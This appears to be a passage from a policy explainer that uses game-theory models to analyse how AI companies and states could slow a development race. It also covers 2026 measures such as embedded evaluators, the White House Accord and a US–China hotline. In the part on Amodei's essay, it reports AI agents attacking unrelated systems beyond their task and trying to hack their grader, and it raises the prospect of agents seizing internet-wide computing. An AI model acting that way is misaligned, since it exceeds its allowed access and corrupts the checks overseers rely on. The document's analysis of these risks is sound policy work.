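The RAND models appear to disagree about repetition because its effect depends on what carries over from one round to the next. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the balance between the countries resets each round, so a country can wait and punish cheating later. If a country that fell behind in one round stayed weaker in the next, it would have reason to act early, as B did in the commitment problem. Sabotage could then be a way to stop the shift, but how much damage it could do is disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country can credibly threaten to stop the other's AI programme this way.

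### What could make promises credible

A country could publicly promise never to use powerful AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such a promise from the United States might not be enough. Breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a country with overwhelming power might not care, and its voters might not object if they gained from the betrayal. In the earlier example, A could gain at least 25 by breaking its promise to keep only 55, so the damage to its reputation would have to outweigh that gain to deter it. The country's leaders, or their aims, could also change after the promise.

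The promise doesn't have to be perfect, however, because the rival is likely to have doubts about the danger. Suppose B is not sure that A will ever gain the technology. If B waits, it gets an equal share of 50 if A never gains the technology and at most 20 if A does. Waiting can then be better than fighting as long as B thinks the chance of A gaining it is below one in three. Patell and Guest add that a promise may need to last only until the rival catches up.

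Gradual steps can reduce the temptation to cheat. If cheating on one large agreement gains 50, w must be at least 0.96. If the two sides divide the agreement into steps, so that cheating on any one gains only 7, w need be only 0.67. Small steps can also help when concessions are a source of power. Fearon found that rivals go to war over such concessions only if even the smallest possible one would sharply change the balance of power. For AI, this favours starting with limits where a single violation would not give either side a decisive lead.

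Each side must also be able to see the other's progress soon enough to respond. In RAND's repeated game, suppose the shared cost is 10, there are no interim returns, and AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving in each round. A country that complies can expect a payoff of 60. If it cheats, it can expect 56 if its rival notices after one round, but 60.5 if the rival takes two. Quick detection may be hard because military and civilian AI are so alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. Such access could help a rival catch up or attack.

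Shared control of key inputs could reduce the shift in power. A rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals take compensating territory. If A gave B enough control over chips or computing power to keep A's chance of winning at 65 percent, A could expect at least 55 from a peaceful deal, compared with 40 from a war now. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building assurances into the hardware, so that a state could show that its AI projects would not upset the balance of power or threaten other countries' nuclear deterrents. These controls would fail if A's new AI could help it build chips that B did not control, because A could then break the deal.

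## Ways to slow a race or make restraint pay

An agreement to slow down is more likely to last if cheating gains little and rivals notice it quickly. Two economic models from autumn 2026 describe when AI companies would slow down out of self-interest and when they would need a rule that binds them all. That autumn, companies and governments also tried several measures, including independent evaluators inside AI companies and a hotline between Washington and Beijing. Most of these measures make restraint easier to see or trust, but few reduce what a developer gains by going faster.

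### When two firms keep to a safe pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed, and they determine how capable an AI system can safely be. If the more advanced firm exceeds this limit, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow the further that firm goes past the limit. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

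Suppose the safe limit advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that racing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 10 points from its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as the safe limit, their profits grow by 5 percent. If the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance beyond the limit, two firms that are level in the race do better by pacing forever when that risk is above 5 percent, because pacing lowers their profit growth by 5 points.

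A firm that expects its rival to race needs a stronger reason to slow down. Suppose it is slightly ahead and has just reached the safe limit. If it paces, it gives up 10 points of its own growth, and its rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore slows down only if the risk is above 10 percent. These two thresholds produce three possibilities:

| Yearly risk of disaster beyond the safe limit | What can last |
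|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, because either firm would abandon a permanent agreement to pace |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects |
| Above 10% | Pacing, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that always raced |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. If the risk is 7 percent and the firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, pacing is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing is worth 8.3 times. Both firms prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. Even a small loss from misplaced trust can be enough to keep a firm from slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that never will gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448.

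The top row is the most worrying for people outside the two firms. A risk of 3 percent a year adds up to about 26 percent over ten years, yet both firms would rather take that risk than slow down, because in this model they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace.

Faster safety work can make restraint worthwhile even if the danger stays the same. If the safe limit advanced at 70 percent of top speed instead of 50 percent, firms would give up less growth by pacing themselves, and the risk thresholds would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 3 and 6 percent. At a risk of 7 percent, constant racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But the firms have to slow down before they are too far beyond the limit, because a pause does not remove the danger from systems they have already built. In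 the original example with a 7 percent risk, two firms that are level would pause only if the safe limit would catch up within about 20 months.

Cooperation between the firms isn't always safe either. Fudenberg and Koh find that, under some conditions, both firms can earn more by taking turns to push ahead and accepting some risk of disaster than by pacing. Regulators therefore can't assume that an agreement that suits the companies also protects the public.

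### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace development can then build a lead in secret, and keeps that lead even if the rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

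In the example, secrecy matters only when the risk is between 5 and 10 percent. Below 5 percent, permanent pacing is unstable even with full transparency, and above 10 percent, pacing is stable however long the delay. At 7 percent, the firms can sustain pacing if the delay is no longer than about 4.7 years. At 5.5 percent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about one year. If all the yearly rates were ten times higher, as they might be in a very fast-moving industry, these delays would be a tenth as long.

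Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and track its unreleased models, could shorten the delay. An evaluator can report a company's progress without revealing its methods, so rivals would learn when to respond but not how to catch up.

Both firms in this model know exactly where the safe limit is, an advantage that real companies lack. A real company that wanted to speed up could argue that the limit was further away than its rivals thought. An evaluator would then have to judge how dangerous a system was as well as how capable.

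### Three labs in a dangerous period

Gan models three equal AI companies from when AI can automate the engineering of new AI systems until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three hoped to gain.

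A lab's expected payoff is

S × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

S is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, T is the number of months the lab takes to finish the period, and r is its monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent. Every lab that survives gets B. One lab also wins Π, a prize for commercial leadership worth three times B. The lab's chance of winning it is p. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together.

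Going slower lets safety knowledge build up before AI becomes more dangerous. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Delay also prolongs exposure to risky systems, but with the numbers Gan chose, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

If a common rule delays all three labs by one month, no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and each loses only 0.25 percent of its expected payoff through discounting. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by more than 0.25 percent, for example from 50 percent to 50.13 percent.

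A lab that delays alone loses the same 0.25 percent, plus another 2.5 percent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. Its delay reduces only the danger from its own work, which is a third of the total. For the lab to gain from delaying alone, a month's delay by all three would have to raise the chance of survival by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. This is 33 times the threshold under a common rule, so competing labs reject many delays that would benefit all of them.

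The table gives the results, including two imaginary cases that each remove one of the lab's reasons to hurry:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it creates, but speed still helps win the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not help win the prize, but each lab counts only a third of its danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
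| A common rule sets the best pace for the three labs together | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The same, but with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

### The prize and the shared hazard

A common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points, from 75 to 6 percent. To find out how much of this drop comes from ending the contest for the prize, Gan removes the contest and the labs' neglect of shared danger one at a time. The contest's share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop. If the labs already count all the danger they create, the risk is 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the drop.

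The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its danger acts as if all its gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize, were worth three times as much. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap and the shared hazard for 35 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the contest would account for 44 percent and the shared hazard for 56.

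These results describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly speed affects the prize to produce that share. Much of the contest's importance therefore follows from that assumption.

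The assumption fails if the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months or its risk is below about 12 percent. Labs would then not settle on spending half their computing power this way, however speed affected the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe was between 5 and 10 percent. Those estimates are of overall risk, which should be lower than the risk at full speed, but they show how much the result depends on the risk assumed at the start.

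The common rule is also far stricter than anything a government has proposed. It would cut capability research to 0.06 percent of computing power, which is close to a halt. Progress still continues in the model because the total supply of computing power doubles every six months and grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Investors might not pay for so many chips if AI barely improved. The 12-month limit in the table's last row is closer to what a government might accept, but it leaves a 47 percent risk.

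### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

If only one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, Gan finds that the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to research only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule for all three. The two rivals still compete with each other and create most of the danger. The lab that slowed down would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to about 1 percent.

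Restraint by one lab can make its rivals go faster. When a lab slows slightly, its rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every survivor gets. With three labs, the rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less than three times as large. In Gan's baseline, the ratio is exactly three.

A voluntary promise by all three labs would have the same weakness. With all three moving at the same pace, each could improve its chance of winning by secretly speeding up, and would bear only a third of the danger it added. The rule therefore needs a way to detect and punish cheating.

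### Publishing every discovery

Gan finds one arrangement that slows the labs to the common pace without requiring a particular speed. If all three labs immediately published their discoveries about AI capabilities, they would work from the same knowledge and none could get ahead. Research would then not improve a lab's chance of winning the prize.

Full openness also makes each lab count all the danger it creates. A lab working separately can speed up and finish earlier while adding to only a third of the danger. When the three labs share everything, one can finish a month earlier only by bringing all three forward a month, so it has to weigh the whole increase in danger against the benefit of that month, which is the same comparison used in the common rule.

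In practice, openness would fall short in several ways. A lab that published its results three months late would have a three-month lead, which would bring back part of the contest. A lab that expected the others to publish everything would gain by keeping its own best ideas secret, so openness would also need enforcement. Published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, and criminals. For example, anyone can download the open-weight model that built attacks on Firefox.

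Releasing a finished model also differs from publishing research while it is under way. A company can let people download an older model while its staff use a better one to build the next. The open-weight models of 2026 are therefore a poor test of Gan's result. They make it easier for followers to catch up, but they do not stop the leaders from trying to stay ahead.

### What companies and governments tried in 2026

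In the terms used earlier, a measure can change the gain from racing alone (T), the value of mutual restraint (R), or what each side believes about the other and about the danger. The main proposals and agreements of 2026 differ in which of these they affect:

| Measure | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Beliefs about how much support a slowdown has inside AI companies |
| Embedded evaluators | How soon others learn that a company has broken its word |
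| One company's voluntary delay | Beliefs about that company, at some cost to its own position |
| A speed limit in law | The gain from racing (T), for every company the law covers |
| White House Accord | The amount of safety work, but not the reward for speed |
| US–China hotline | Beliefs about what caused an incident |

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories asked Washington to back international work on the tools needed for a managed slowdown. The statement did not bind any company. But an executive who learns that many of a rival's engineers want to slow down may become more confident that the rival would keep an agreement, and players in a stag hunt lack this kind of confidence.

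Anthropic's chief executive took up the employees' phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The other was an incident in which a large group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable group could take control of computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. An incident can make restraint more attractive if it raises several companies' estimates of the risk they all share.

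Amodei also answered the old objection that developers would not know how to use a pause. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when AI models were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any coherent way. Researchers can now study these problems in real systems, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

The plan had three steps. Each leading company would give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks and called them the key to verifying any promise about speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evaluators would help in the middle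 range of risk, where firms will slow down if they can detect cheating soon enough. They would not persuade a company that preferred to race.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support for pacing, but a company that praises a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the slowdown begins.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. By the end of November, Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

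Such a delay might achieve little on its own. In Gan's scenario, if one of three evenly matched labs slowed its research enough to finish six weeks later, its chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33 to about 31 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 74 percent. The delay could do more by showing rivals that Anthropic is willing to give something up.

The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This targets the feedback described earlier, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Parekh (2026, *AI*), citing Reuters, says Amodei's proposed law would set the wait at 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new model every 90 days, a 90-day wait could at most double the time between generations. The real effect would probably be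 smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

Unlike a waiting period that a company imposes on itself, one that binds every company reduces what each can gain by going faster and leaves their relative positions roughly unchanged. Of the measures in the table, a speed limit in law comes closest to Gan's common rule, though it is much weaker.

Amodei thinks voluntary restraint can also spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If safety attracts talented staff and customers, a careful company gives up less of the prize than Gan's model implies. But Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay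 near the front to set this example, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei acknowledges this tension and accepts that the strategy would still work to some extent if Anthropic were behind. Competition for staff is also likely to spread practices that recruits can see and value, which may not include a delay that sets the company back.

On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police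 yourselves." The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not mention how fast companies develop AI.

The accord could still make AI safer if the audits lead companies to do more safety work. Suppose the audits led every lab in Gan's scenario to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. The risk in a race would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because the labs would respond to the reduced danger by raising the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would cancel between a quarter and a third of the gain by racing faster.

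Also in September, when China's president made a state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline could interrupt the spiral Jervis described, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. If an AI system developed in one country escaped and attacked computers in the other, a quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. Reports of serious accidents could also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which would help because one overconfident government is enough to start a race. But each government would have to believe reports that the other had reason to distort. A hotline also would not reduce the gains from racing, so it could not turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

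### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could also try to deter a rival from racing by threatening to wreck its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself. A state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how threats against data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

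The threat of sabotage works by lowering T, the payoff for racing alone. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, a side got 6 for racing alone and 5 for mutual restraint. If sabotage would leave the racer with only 1, racing alone becomes worse than mutual restraint once the racer puts the chance of successful sabotage above 20 percent. The threat can therefore deter a side from racing even if the sabotage would probably fail, and neither side has to trust the other's intentions.

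Carrying out the threat is more dangerous. Suppose the restrained side would get a payoff of 2 if it let its rival win. Sabotage would restore its payoff to 5 but might start a war that would lower it by 100. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 3 percent, so even a small risk of war could make the threat hard to believe between nuclear powers. Fearon doubts that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. If he is right, the threat is also less believable because a state that still feels safe behind its nuclear weapons has less reason to risk sabotage.

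Deterrence could also fail by accident. A government might mistake a commercial data centre for a secret military project, or a software fault for an attack. If it believed its rival was only weeks from a decisive advantage, it would have little time to check. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

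Threats of sabotage also give each side reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or put them underground. Those steps would make it harder for either side to verify an agreement or detect cheating in time.

### Whom a slowdown would protect

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want rules that would protect them from competition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this objection to Anthropic in particular. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit that holds everyone to the same pace also preserves the leader's lead. Karpf therefore objects to letting Amodei, or the industry as a whole, decide the limits.

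In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A common rule for three labs reduces the risk to 6 percent, a much larger reduction than removing one lab would achieve. The leading companies could still use these results to argue for keeping newcomers out, which would benefit them, and a government that took the figures literally might try it.

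Some of what Amodei asks for would not help an established company. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and he does not want compliance with AI regulations to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would be more likely to seek one lenient national law and immunity for companies that follow it. Whatever his motives, they are a poor guide to whether a rule would work. A government can test that by asking whether the rule would slow its proposer as much as its rivals, and whether someone independent would enforce it.

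Antitrust law is a more practical obstacle. Governments normally forbid competitors to agree to hold back better products, because customers have to wait for them. Gan explains that US officials judge qualifying joint research and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of an agreement against the harm to competition. A shared safety standard has a better chance of passing this test than an agreement on prices or output, but a research limit meant to delay new products would be harder to defend. Even the White House Accord, which has no such limit, may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards.

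Amodei accepts that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty, because each company would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private deal with its competitors. It would also bind companies that did not want to join.

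### Rivals who do not join

An American law or an agreement among democracies would not bind China. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei responds that the United States has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. He supports three bills that would tighten controls on chips. If China cannot catch up quickly, American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

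The length of the lead limits this strategy. Raschka's comparison put the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the leading American models in early December, so a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. The true gap may be longer, because American companies have unreleased models and more computing power, or shorter, because Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. A democratic coalition that slowed by a year or two, as Amodei hopes, would need a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

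Export controls can slow a rival that has not promised restraint, but they also convince some people in Beijing that the United States wants to keep China behind permanently. China would have less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down together. A government could reduce this distrust by saying which controls it would lift in return for verified limits, though it would then face the commitment problem described earlier.

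Other countries would share the danger without having a say. *the limits of a coalition of democracies*, an essay responding to Amodei, argues that risks on the scale he describes require more than a coalition of democracies. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verifying advanced AI and would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. It also proposes an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body could make limits seem fairer to countries that suspect the United States of protecting its lead. But negotiations among nearly two hundred governments could take longer than the 18 months in Gan's scenario, and the body's rulings would have little effect if the United States or China refused to let inspectors in.

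### What a delay would cost

A slower race would delay the benefits of AI as well as its dangers, and a delayed cure can't help people who die before it arrives. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Gan leaves out most of these losses. The labs in the model care about what they will be worth at the end of the dangerous period, so the model does not count what customers lose by waiting for better AI. It also omits what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe. The pace that is best for the three labs may therefore be too slow or too fast for society.

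For a rough comparison of the two omissions, suppose society gets the benefits of advanced AI only if it avoids a catastrophe, and discounts them at 5 percent a year. The common rule in the main scenario delays the benefits by 51 months, which reduces their value by about a fifth. But it raises the chance of receiving them from 25 to 94 percent, so their expected value triples. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the best common rule delays the benefits by about 30 months, which reduces their value by 12 percent. It raises the chance of receiving them from 75 to 96 percent, so their expected value rises by only about an eighth.

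If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, a 30-month delay would lose more than it gained on this calculation, even if it removed the danger completely. Someone who thought a catastrophe would be much worse than missing the benefits, because it could kill people who would otherwise have lived, would accept the delay at a lower risk, while someone with a fatal illness might reject it at a higher risk.
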